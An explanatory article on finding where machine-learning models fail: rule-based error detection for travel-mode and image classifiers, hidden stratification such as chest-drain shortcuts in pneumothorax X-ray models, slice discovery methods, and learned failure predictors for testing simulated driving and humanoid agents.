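In four sessions, teams tracked their figures separately for groups they considered meaningful, such as countries or device types. This helped one team when its model's predictions shifted. Every group had changed, though in different ways, which suggested a fault inside the system rather than an event in one market. The cause was an outage in another system that supplied its data.

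Participants in two sessions wanted to go further and write down how a model should behave in particular scenarios. Leest and colleagues see two obstacles to this. Teams have to get the knowledge out of people, and they have to decide which scenarios deserve a rule because they can't cover them all. Coworkers may also disagree about what a correct result is. If 10% of customers belong to the group a model is meant to identify, data scientists may be satisfied when it picks out 10%. Business managers may instead judge the model by whether it triggers the number of interventions they want, so whoever writes the check would have to choose between these standards.

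## Movement tracks and image labels: choosing error rules from expert conditions

A person who writes a fixed check, such as the one for flickering cars, has to judge whether it is worth using. With *error detection rules*, people propose conditions that might accompany a model's mistakes, and an algorithm uses the model's past answers to select which conditions to keep for each label. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for software that uses location data to work out how people travel.

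### What a rule does to a label

A rule marks an answer y as an error if the model assigned y and at least one selected condition for y holds:

error ← (model assigned y) and (condition 1 or condition 2 or …).

Each label has its own list of conditions, so a speed of 60 km/h can count against "walk" but not "train". The software withdraws a marked answer and treats the label as unknown.

Suppose a model labels 100 journeys "bus" and is right about 80 of them. Its precision for that label, the share of "bus" answers that are right, is 80%. A condition holds for 15 of the 100 journeys, and the model is wrong about 12 of those. Withdrawing all 15 answers leaves 85, of which 77 are right, so precision rises to 77/85, or about 90.6%. This also removes 3 correct answers. If the data contain 100 real bus journeys, recall, the share of them that the model labels "bus", falls from 80% to 77%.

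To see when this works in general, let the model assign a label N times and be wrong E times, and let a condition flag n of those answers, e of them wrong. Precision rises exactly when the error rate among the remaining answers is lower than it was before:

(E − e)/(N − n) < E/N.

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term NE leaves

e/n > E/N.

So precision rises exactly when the error rate among flagged answers exceeds the error rate among all answers with that label. In other words, the condition's lift for that label has to be above 1. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, prove this without assuming that any of the quantities are independent, and they also give the size of the gain:

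gain = n/(N − n) × (e/n − E/N).

For the bus label, this is 15/85 × (0.80 − 0.20), or about 10.6 percentage points.

The same condition can therefore help one label and harm another. If 30% of the answers it flags are wrong, it raises precision for a label with a 20% error rate and lowers it for one with a 40% error rate. Even if three quarters of the answers a condition flags are correct, it would still improve the bus label's precision, because the 25% that are wrong exceed the label's 20% error rate. Checking the effect on recall requires a second test.

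### How the algorithm selects conditions

Xi and colleagues' algorithm sets a limit, ε, on how far a label's recall may fall. With 100 real bus journeys and ε set to 5%, the rule may discard at most 5 correct answers. The algorithm first drops every condition that would break the limit on its own, then picks the remaining condition that catches the most errors. It repeats both steps, counting the errors caught and correct answers discarded by each candidate together with the conditions already picked, until no candidate fits within the limit.

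Suppose there are three candidates for the bus label, and each discards different correct answers.

| Condition | Errors caught | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 |
| B | 8, including 7 that A catches | 1 |
| C | 4, none of which A catches | 2 |

The algorithm picks A first. It then picks C, which catches four more errors, over B, which catches only one more. The rule with A and C discards 5 correct answers, so adding B would exceed the limit. The final rule flags 21 answers, 16 of them wrong, and raises the label's precision to 75/79, or about 95%.

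The published procedure never checks whether a new condition catches any further errors, so it can use up the rest of its allowance on conditions that only discard correct answers. Applying the inequality above to the remaining answers would prevent this.

### How people travel

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted software that could model normal human movement, including in places where people travel in ways missing from the training data. Xi and colleagues give paid scooters, auto-rickshaws and the boats of Venice as examples. They tested their rules on GPS tracks from the public GeoLife collection, labelled as walk, bike, bus, drive or train. Earlier studies had often put parts of the same journey in both the training and test data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is, so Xi and colleagues did not split journeys between the two.

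Xi and colleagues used two kinds of condition. One compared a track's speed with a limit based on the highest speeds in the training data. The others came from separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label, such as "bus." Only the speed limit expresses knowledge about travel, and they did not score it separately. Their results show that the selection method works, but not how much the speed limit contributed.

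The table covers three neural networks. The CNN is the simplest, the LRCN adds a component that follows a track over time, and the LRCNa adds another that weighs different parts of the track.

| Network | Alarms that were errors | Errors caught | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 98.7% | 98.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| LRCN | 99.6% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| LRCNa | 99.9% | 94.1% | 75.1% | 76.3% |

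The rules were best at finding the CNN's errors, but its accuracy did not improve. Accuracy rises only if the software replaces a wrong label with the right one. For this, Xi and colleagues used a second set of rules, which assign a new label when a certain condition and a certain answer occur together.

Shakarian and colleagues explain that correction is harder than detection because a condition can be good evidence that "bus" is wrong but poor evidence for any single alternative. Suppose that 7 of the 15 flagged bus journeys were car journeys. If all 15 were relabelled as "drive", only 47% of the new labels would be correct. If "drive" was previously right 80% of the time, its precision would fall.

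Xi and colleagues also trained the networks without walks or car journeys, then tested them on all five kinds of travel. Rules learned from the same reduced data could not assign the two missing labels, but accuracy still improved by 6.4% to 8.5%, which the researchers attribute to error detection. When they gave the rule learner 20% of the samples from the missing kinds, accuracy reached 65% for all three networks, an improvement of 17% to 18%.

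### Image labels at two levels

Some image classifiers give each picture a broad label and a narrow one, such as "tank" and "T-72". If the narrow label is "T-72" and the broad one is "self-propelled artillery", at least one must be wrong. An expert could list every forbidden pair. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) instead paired every label at one level, as a candidate condition, with every label at the other, and used the data to find which pairs go with errors. They also used the answers of a weaker second model and of yes-or-no classifiers as candidate conditions.

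They also changed what the algorithm maximises. The original looks for the rule that catches the most errors within the recall limit. The new version maximises the *F1 score* for detecting errors, which combines the precision and recall of the alarms:

F1 = 2e / (n + E).

In the bus example, condition A alone scores 24/35, or 0.69, and A with C scores 32/41, or 0.78. The new algorithm ignores candidates that catch no further errors, and at the end keeps the best-scoring list it has found.

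Kricheli and colleagues compared both algorithms with a neural network trained to recognise the classifier's errors. They used three image collections: about 9,400 pictures of military vehicles, 50 ImageNet classes, and 36 OpenImage classes. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Images | Neural error detector | Original rule selection | New rule selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
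| ImageNet | 69.0 | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| OpenImage | 63.7 | 46.5 | 65.8 |

Both rule learners had the same candidate conditions, so the 19-point gap on OpenImage comes from how each one selected from them. The selection method made little difference on military vehicles.

Contradictory labels can explain only a small part of these scores. The military classifier gave contradictory labels for 7.8% of test images, but its narrow label was wrong for 45.7%. Even if every contradiction had raised an alarm, the alarms would have covered at most about 17% of the images with an error. Most of the detection must have come from the other models' outputs.

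The contradictions were more useful for training. When Kricheli and colleagues retrained the military classifier with a penalty for breaking the rules it had learned, its accuracy on narrow labels rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and contradictory pairs fell to 5.4%. Gains on the other two collections were smaller, at 0.5 and 2.4 points.

### Unfamiliar weather

A rule learned in one environment may not work in another. To test this, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, simulated drone pictures of a city. They trained six object detectors, one on clear pictures and one each on pictures with rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves. The test pictures mixed these effects. One expert condition checked whether the inside of a box was green, and another checked for overlapping pedestrian and vehicle boxes, which should not occur.

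The rules helped the clear-weather detector most. On the hardest of three test sets, its precision rose from 16% to 54%, while its recall fell only from 14% to 13%. This means the rules withdrew roughly 70% of its detections, almost all of them wrong. But the detector still missed 87% of the objects, and the rules can't recover those because they only withdraw detections. The snow and dust detectors gained two or three points of precision and lost up to five points of recall. The rules changed nothing for the maple-leaf, rain and fog detectors on any test set.

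Shakarian and colleagues suggest that conditions based on logical contradictions are the most likely to carry over to new environments. An object cannot be both a vehicle and a tree, whatever the weather, but a condition that relies on trees being green may fail when they are covered in snow.

### Several detectors at once

If one detector's label is withdrawn, another detector's label may still be correct. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) therefore combined the six weather detectors, each with its own error rules. A program then chooses which labels to accept from each detector, such as "pedestrian" from the fog detector. It labels as many objects as it can while keeping contradictions below a set limit. If an object still has two labels, the program keeps the one with the higher confidence.

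Across 15 test sets of mixed weather, this improved F1 for recognising objects by an average of 13.6% and accuracy by 16.6%, both relative to the best single detector's scores. In one of the hardest sets, F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.21, while a majority vote among the detectors scored 0.05.

That advantage over voting disappeared in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer detectors. A simple vote among the detectors that had seen an object reached an average F1 of 0.636, and the more exact version of the new method reached 0.632. Votes that required more than half of the detectors to see the object, or counted a missing detection as a vote, reached only 0.46. How the votes are counted may explain much of the earlier gap.

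The combined method did better than the simple vote when the researchers simulated an attack that forced three of the six detectors to agree on a wrong label. With 90% of objects under attack, it scored 0.42, compared with 0.35 for the simple vote.

All these scores depend on information that a drone in flight does not have. The researchers used the objects' true positions to match boxes from different detectors, and in the 2026 study they first removed every box that matched no real object. Leiva and colleagues list automatic detection of these false boxes as future work.

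### Expert conditions against learned ones

The 2026 study also replaced the expert conditions with learned ones. The detector describes each object internally with 1,024 numbers. For every label, the software finds three typical descriptions in the training data. It then measures how far the description of a new object is from all the typical ones, and a second model turns these distances into a probability of error. The only condition is that this probability exceeds a threshold, so nobody has to know what a pedestrian should look like in the new surroundings.

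On the published test sets, the two kinds of condition led to F1 scores that differed by less than 0.002. The simple vote, which uses no error rules, scored about the same. Leiva and colleagues conclude that the software can do without expert knowledge with no measurable loss, but the similar scores may mean only that neither kind of condition influenced the final answers much.

The expert rules and the learned rules flagged mostly different detections. On one test set, the expert rules alone flagged 4,921, the learned rules alone flagged 3,347, and both flagged 405, or 4.7% of the total. The learned rules tend to catch objects that look odd to one particular detector, while the expert rules catch mistakes of position and shape. Combining them lowered F1. On one difficult dataset, the expert rules scored 0.344 and the learned rules 0.342, but withdrawing every detection that either had flagged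 scored 0.330. Each set of rules discards some correct detections, and the combined rule discards all the correct detections that either set would.

### Rules from descriptions of a question

Experts can also supply the vocabulary for describing inputs and let an algorithm build the conditions. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (Gao, Singh and Mooney, 2022) did this for ViLBERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, and RoBERTa, a language model tested on common-sense questions. Each example was described by the words in its question and correct answer, and picture examples also by a caption and the objects in view. A dictionary added broader terms, so that "shirt" also counted as "clothing". A rule learner then searched for combinations of these features that were associated with errors.

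It found 404 rules for ViLBERT, covering 14.1% of that model's errors, and 81 for RoBERTa, covering 60.8%. ViLBERT was wrong on 82.7% of questions that began with "what" and mentioned a letter, because it could not read text. Other rules exposed a fault in the scoring. ViLBERT often lost marks on "where" questions for reasonable answers, such as "field" when the expected answer was "soccer field".

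Gao and colleagues used 40 of the rules to send questions about text to a second model that can read. Accuracy on the main test rose from 69.64% to 69.82%. The gain was small partly because the rules redirected only 3.86% of the questions.

Some of the rules can't be used to monitor a running model. For example, one rule is that RoBERTa fails when the correct answer contains "kitchen", but nobody has the correct answer while the model is running. Developers can still use such a rule to decide what to teach the model.

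### Adding up the inputs

The right feature can reduce a complicated pattern to a one-line rule. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) learned rules for when conventional control and network systems fail their tests. One system divides an internet connection among eight classes of traffic so that video calls run smoothly. The rule learned for this system predicts failure when the total flow in classes 5, 6 and 7 exceeds 75% of their combined maximum.

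Suppose each class can carry 10 units, so the limit on total flow is 22.5. Flows of 8, 8 and 8 exceed it, as do flows of 10, 10 and 3. A rule learner given only the separate flows would need many rules to cover every such combination, but it needs only one if it is given the sum.

A domain expert confirmed that failures above this limit happen because the test overloads the network, not because of a design fault. Another rule predicted that an autopilot would not reach its target altitude if the pilot kept the nose down and the throttle low for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook confirmed this. Across all the systems, the learned rules classified tests correctly 83% of the time on average, with a precision of 72% and a recall of 88%. Engineers can use these rules to avoid hours of simulation on tests that are bound to fail.

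### Rare and missing conditions

Using data to select conditions works badly for those that rarely occur. When 12 of 15 flagged answers are wrong, a standard 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 52% to 96%, well above the bus label's 20%. If a condition flags only three answers and two are wrong, the interval runs from 9% to 99%, which is too wide to show whether the condition helps.

Searching through many candidates makes this worse. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, an irrelevant condition that applies to three answers has a 0.8% chance of picking out only wrong ones. Among 1,000 such conditions, about eight will do so. Two of Gao and colleagues' published rules for RoBERTa have a 100% error rate and cover 1.06% and 1.41% of cases. Those percentages match 3 and 4 cases out of 283, so each rule probably rests on a handful of questions. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of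 the data to test their rules and dropped any that were right less than 60% of the time, but that tenth would usually contain none of those few questions.

Held-back data also matter because a network usually makes fewer mistakes on its training examples than on new ones, which leaves the rule-learning algorithm fewer errors to learn from. Xi et al. and Ngu et al. learned their rules from the models' training examples.

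More data cannot make up for a condition that nobody proposed. A classifier with only five travel modes may label a boat trip in Venice "bike" because the speeds are similar. The condition "the track crosses open water" would expose the mistake, but the algorithm can select it only if someone has thought to compare the tracks with a map. A person reviewing the errors that no rule caught may notice the canals and add the condition to the list. The algorithm can then use the data to determine whether to keep it.

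## Chest X-rays: patients hidden inside a good average score

A neural network was meant to detect pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air trapped between it and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors found a failure condition that nobody had listed. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out, so the network was worst at finding patients who had not been treated yet.

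Hospitals often X-ray a patient again after inserting a drain to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so many of the images labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain. The drain is easy to see, while the edge of a slightly collapsed lung is so faint that radiologists often miss it. Training rewards a network for the right label whichever clue it uses, so the network can learn to look for the drain. Untreated patients don't have a drain, and they need the diagnosis most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Patients with a drain are already out of most of the danger.

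### How the average hides them

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax.

| | Patients | Detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

The model misses half of the untreated patients, despite its average of 86%. If 90% of the patients at another hospital have drains, it would detect 855 + 50 = 905 of 1,000 there. Its score would rise to 90.5%, although it is no better for either group.

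Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The term means that a class contains subsets without labels of their own, and that a model may do much worse on some of them. They expected models to do worse on subsets that are rare, badly labelled or hard to see, and on those that lack a misleading clue such as the drain.

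An experiment on a standard collection of small everyday photographs showed the effect of rarity. Removing three quarters of the dolphin images from the training set lowered accuracy on the broad class "marine mammals" by only 4 points, from 69% to 65%, but lowered accuracy on dolphins by 14 points, from 78% to 64%.

### Three ways to search

Experts can list the subclasses in advance and label the test images accordingly, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. They tried it on a network that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. A radiologist had sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The network found only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure is based on about four misses.

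Schema completion also exposed a weak slice in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random abnormal image higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.98 for images with metal implants, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, partly because just 60% of the degenerative cases had originally been labelled abnormal.

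An expert's list protects only against the subclasses on it. In an error audit, the expert instead looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, which has labels for 14 conditions but not for drains. The radiologist labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one.

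| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Detected at a 50% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

These figures are not quite consistent. If both groups were compared with the same pneumothorax-free X-rays, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, about 0.91. Even so, the gap between the groups is large.

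An audit depends on someone recognising the pattern, and an auditor may never notice a rare one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried using the k-means algorithm to sort cases into clusters by the network's internal values. For pneumothorax, 17% of cases had drains in the cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. On MURA, the method failed. Degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, so an analyst would have had no reason to suspect the slice that the expert's list had exposed.

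### The drain in later models

Other networks show the same gap. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that classifiers did better on patients with drains in both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large models pretrained on medical images by training a simple classifier on each model's outputs. Most did well on small pneumothoraces when the patient had a drain, but none did better than guessing when there was no drain.

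The drain can also cause false alarms. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and text. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the model gave higher scores to those with a drain.

An unrecorded drain can make another feature look responsible for a classifier's failures. On CheXpert, classifiers detected pneumothorax less well in one sex than in the other. Drains were not equally common in men and women, and when *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) balanced the data by drains, the difference in detection was no longer significant. A rule based on the patient's sex would have missed the main cause.

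But a network need not depend on the tube. The model in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) performed about as well on images without a tube as on images with one. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial system that detects up to 124 findings. It did not perform meaningfully worse in any of their subgroups, which they defined partly by drains. A hospital therefore has to test its own model before it adopts a rule about drains.

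### Grouping the errors automatically

*Slice discovery* methods are meant to automate the auditor's work. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best known, which has three steps.

First, a model trained on images and text turns each X-ray into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Next, the method sorts the images into groups. For an image with embedding u, correct label y and predicted label ŷ, the fit with group j is proportional to

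P(j) × P(u | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ.

If γ is 0, the method groups images by appearance alone. If γ is large, it puts all missed pneumothoraces together even if they look nothing alike. The user has to find a value in between. The method then describes each group with phrases whose embeddings lie close to it.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weak slices, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%, and it gave the slice's exact name in 35% of settings. These figures don't measure how many of the groups it proposes in ordinary use are real.

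Radiology reports seldom mention equipment that isn't there, which makes missing chest drains hard to describe. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for what is present in the images that the classifier gets right. Its software compares the average embedding of correctly classified images with that of misclassified ones and retrieves the report sentences that best match the difference. For pneumothorax, several of those sentences mentioned chest drains. GPT-4o, a language model, then proposes features the classifier may depend on, and the software measures accuracy on images with and without each feature.

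For pneumothorax patients in ChestX-ray14, accuracy was about 98% with chest tubes and 31% without. Elsewhere, the LADDER paper gives 60.3% for patients without tubes. The figures may differ because LADDER itself estimates which images show a tube. Retraining the classifier's last layer on data balanced by the proposed features raised accuracy for patients without tubes from 60.3% to 76.2%. Clinicians are meant to validate the proposed features before any such retraining.

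### Testing the proposed slices

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted weaknesses in chest X-ray classifiers and checked whether a version of Domino could find them. They made medical devices a misleading clue for a pneumothorax classifier, gave a heart-enlargement classifier very few side views of patients with the condition, and corrupted some of the labels for frontal views. The method could use the image, the written report, the *metadata* stored with the image (such as the camera position), or a combination of these.

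The table shows how many of the ten most typical images in the best group belonged to the planted slice, averaged over 100 runs. The baseline is the slice's share of all errors, with no grouping.

| Information used | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47% | 30% | 67% |
| Image | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Metadata | 54% | 91% | 36% |
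| Report and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |

Metadata worked best for side views because it records the view directly. For devices, even the best combination produced a group in which more than a third of the typical images came from patients outside the slice. The words that distinguished the errors were still useful and included "tube" and "line". For wrong labels, grouping the images by appearance did not improve on the baseline.

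These scores are also generous, because the method proposed up to five groups and Liu and colleagues reported the one that best matched the planted slice. A hospital wouldn't know which group was the right one, so it would have to examine all of them.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses that nobody had planted. They sorted CheXpert images into 15 groups and compared the results with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex, other illnesses and visible artefacts. For detecting an enlarged heart, most discovered groups had an accuracy of around 90%, but some fell below 60%. No group defined by a recorded attribute had accuracy that low.

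The images in a low-scoring group may not share a cause of failure. In a parallel test on skin lesions, the classifier had an accuracy of only 5% on a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions. At that accuracy, it must have called at least 680 of the harmless lesions malignant, so the group consists mostly of false alarms. The method uses the classifier's predictions to form groups, so it may have put these lesions together partly because they received the same answer. Bissoto and colleagues did find that the skin groups matched visible features such as colour and size, but the X-ray groups matched the recorded attributes poorly. No clinician reviewed the groups, so we don't know how many were medically meaningful.

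A radiologist could have named some of the discovered slices. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), the sampled errors on ill patients in CheXpert were all frontal views, and those on healthy patients were all views from the left side. Categories that clinicians already use can also predict errors when tested directly. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that mammography models were more likely to miss architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after allowing for breast density, race and age.

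Other slices may have no medical name. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays by how much of each image consists of broad shapes and how much of fine detail or noise. The AUC varied up to nearly twice as much between these groups as between random groups of the same size. Neither visible differences in the images nor patient demographics readily explained the variation.

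Halimi and colleagues also pooled the images that didn't fit into any large group. Performance on this pool was often much worse than average, but in some tests it was better. An unusual mixture of details is therefore a reason to check the model, but it doesn't reliably predict failure.

### Confirming a slice with few labels

All these methods need correct labels to measure how well a model does on each group, and all except Halimi and colleagues' grouping and Bissoto and colleagues' version of Domino also need them to form the groups. In medicine, specialists provide the labels. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, try to use the specialists' time well.

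They link similar images and define a failure pattern as a connected set of at least M misclassified images. The user chooses M based on how much evidence they require. In each round, an algorithm selects a few unlabelled images, experts label them, and the algorithm updates its estimate of where other errors lie. It selects some images close to known errors, to confirm a suspected pattern, and others unlike those already labelled, to find new patterns.

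Suppose 10,000 unlabelled X-rays include a slice of 100, and the model gets 50 of those wrong. If M is 5, a radiologist who labels images at random must label 5/0.005 = 1,000 on average to find five errors from the slice. At two minutes each, that takes 33 hours. The radiologist finds the first such error after about 200 images. If they then label the 20 most similar images and half are also errors, 220 labels are enough, and they take just over 7 hours.

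Isolated errors, which belong to no pattern, reduce the saving. If the model also makes them on 4.5% of the images, the first 200 labelled images will include about nine. Checking 20 neighbours of each adds 180 labels and brings the total to 400, or about 13 hours.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, measured such savings on online comments rather than medical images. Their software requested labels for the comments whose membership in a given slice was least certain. With 250 labels out of a possible 12,504, it identified membership of one slice with 85.8% accuracy. That figure may overstate how well the method works, because a classifier that put every comment outside a rare slice would also score well. Slices about a named group, such as Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, but results for some slices defined by readers' reactions,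 such as "sad", barely improved with 1,000.

Experts may still disagree about what they have confirmed. Nguyen and Nguyen point out that two specialists could reasonably interpret the same group of misclassified brain scans differently.

### From a slice to a referral rule

Once clinicians have confirmed that a model misses untreated pneumothoraces, a hospital could send the X-rays at risk of being misread to a radiologist. Referring every patient who has no drain and whom the model has cleared would send the radiologist many X-rays without a pneumothorax, because most people who have a chest X-ray have neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. Suppose the model from the first example processes 10,000 X-rays.

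| | X-rays | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 400 | 20 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | 50 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 200 | – |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 9,300 | – |

If the model raises no false alarms, the rule refers 9,350 X-rays, of which 50 are misses. Its precision is 0.53%, while the model misses a pneumothorax in 0.7% of all X-rays. The rule's lift is therefore about 0.76, which is worse than choosing X-rays at random. The model does poorly on pneumothorax without a drain, but before the diagnosis we only know whether there is a drain. A rule to refer subtle hip fractures has the same problem, since nobody can tell that a fracture is subtle before finding it.

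A better rule combines the missing drain with the model's score. The hospital could refer patients without a drain at a lower score than for other patients. If this rule flagged 30 of the 50 missed cases and 5% of the 9,300 patients with neither condition, the radiologist would review 495 X-rays. Precision would be about 6% and lift nearly 9.

Applying even this rule requires knowing whether a drain is present. ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert don't record drains, so researchers train a second network to detect them. The detector in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* reached an AUC of 0.977 for standard tubes on 2,977 images that radiologists had labelled. The one in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reached 0.84 on only 60 test images. Its developers kept only images with scores in the top or bottom tenth of the range seen in validation, which would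 discard roughly four fifths of similar images. Researchers can discard images when they build a dataset, but a hospital has to decide about every patient.

The kind of error matters too. The drain detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly, so its only mistakes were marking drains on X-rays that had none. That was a reasonable choice for labeling experimental data, but in a referral rule, those mistakes would exempt untreated patients from the extra check.

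Metadata can replace a detector for some features, such as the camera view, if someone recorded them properly. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* (2023) reports missing entries and impossible values in records from an established screening service, which had not collected them for this kind of analysis. It describes repairing such a dataset afterwards as extremely difficult. Halimi and colleagues' groups avoid this problem because software can calculate the mixture of broad shapes and fine detail from any X-ray, even though no radiologist would have thought to record it.

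## Simulated driving and robots: failure predictors learned from data

The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains could look through a network's mistakes. When a system almost never fails, experts have few mistakes, if any, to study, and testers may not find even one.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) proposed a method that learns from the records of a system's own training which situations are likely to make it fail, so nobody has to specify the features associated with failure. They tested it at DeepMind on two simulated *agents*, programs that learn to act by trial and error. One agent drives a racing car and fails if it hits a wall. The other keeps a humanoid body standing and fails if the head drops below 0.7 m.

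### Too few failures to learn from

Each trial run, or *episode*, begins from a starting condition x. For the car, x is the shape of the track, which 12 numbers describe. For the humanoid, it is the initial pose. The *failure probability predictor* estimates

f(x) = P(the agent fails, given that it starts from x).

If f(x) is 0.02, the agent fails in about 2 of every 100 episodes on that track. This probability can be strictly between 0 and 1 because chance also affects each episode.

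Running the finished agent many times and fitting a classifier to the outcomes is a poor way to learn f, because the agent rarely fails. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes would produce about three falls, far too few to learn from, and there is a 6.5% chance that they would produce none. A search also can't move gradually towards failure, as the one guided by expert-chosen conditions did with TaxiNet, because each episode is recorded only as a failure or not.

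Uesato and colleagues therefore learned f from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often. Training already produces records of these versions. It also adds random noise to some of the humanoid's movements so that the agent tries new things, and the noisier versions fall more. The predictor takes the starting condition and a description of the agent, θ, which records how far training had progressed and how much noise there was. Testers can then use it to estimate failures at the end of training, without noise. The researchers left out the earliest episodes, when the agents failed very often.

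People still supplied some domain knowledge. They chose the 12 numbers that describe a track and decided what counts as a failure. They also trained the car on sharper bends than it would meet in the tests, which made failures about 20 times rarer.

### Finding a failure quickly

The method draws 1,000 tracks at random, calculates f for each, and runs the car only on the track with the highest value. If the car survives, the software draws a new batch. For the humanoid, each batch contains 10,000 poses. Calculating f takes far less time than simulating an episode. The method uses random batches because a learned f contains errors, and its highest value overall may be one of them. If f were exact, the fastest way to find a failure would be to test the starting condition with the highest f repeatedly.

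Across five driving agents, this method needed a median of 5 episodes to find a failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, the medians were 33 with this method and 110,000 with random testing. Including the time to train the predictor, the search took about 6 minutes instead of 2.7 hours for the car, and 76 minutes instead of 77 hours for the humanoid. Batches ten times larger reduced the medians further, to 3 episodes for the car and 11 for the humanoid.

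Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this method took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and one of the five agents passed every repeated case although it could still fall from other poses. For the car, fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and none of them caused another crash. A system can therefore stop failing in the cases where it failed during training but still fail in others.

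### Estimating how often the agent fails

A tester who runs only difficult cases will overestimate the failure rate. The second use of f corrects for this. The software picks starting conditions with a probability proportional to how often they normally occur multiplied by √f, then gives each failure a weight that compensates for the uneven selection:

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failures) / (number of tests),

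where the weight of a failure at x is m/√f(x), and m is the average of √f over ordinary starting conditions.

Suppose 90% of tracks are easy, 10% are hard, and f is exact. The average of √f is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.018.

| Tracks | Share of all tracks | f | √f | Share of tests | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50% | 1.8 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 50% | 0.2 |

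Hard tracks are five times as common in the tests as among all tracks, so each failure on one counts as a fifth of a failure. If 2,000 tests produce 8 failures, all on hard tracks, the unweighted rate is 8/2,000, or 0.4%. The weighted estimate is 8 × 0.2/2,000, or 0.08%, close to the true rate of 0.09%. An ordinary random sample of 2,000 tracks would contain fewer than two failures on average.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root gives the estimate with the smallest variance. In this example, the variance is almost two thirds lower than with ordinary random sampling. Choosing tracks in proportion to f itself would give exactly the same variance as random sampling. In this example, 90% of the tests would then be on hard tracks, but a rare failure on an easy one would count nine times.

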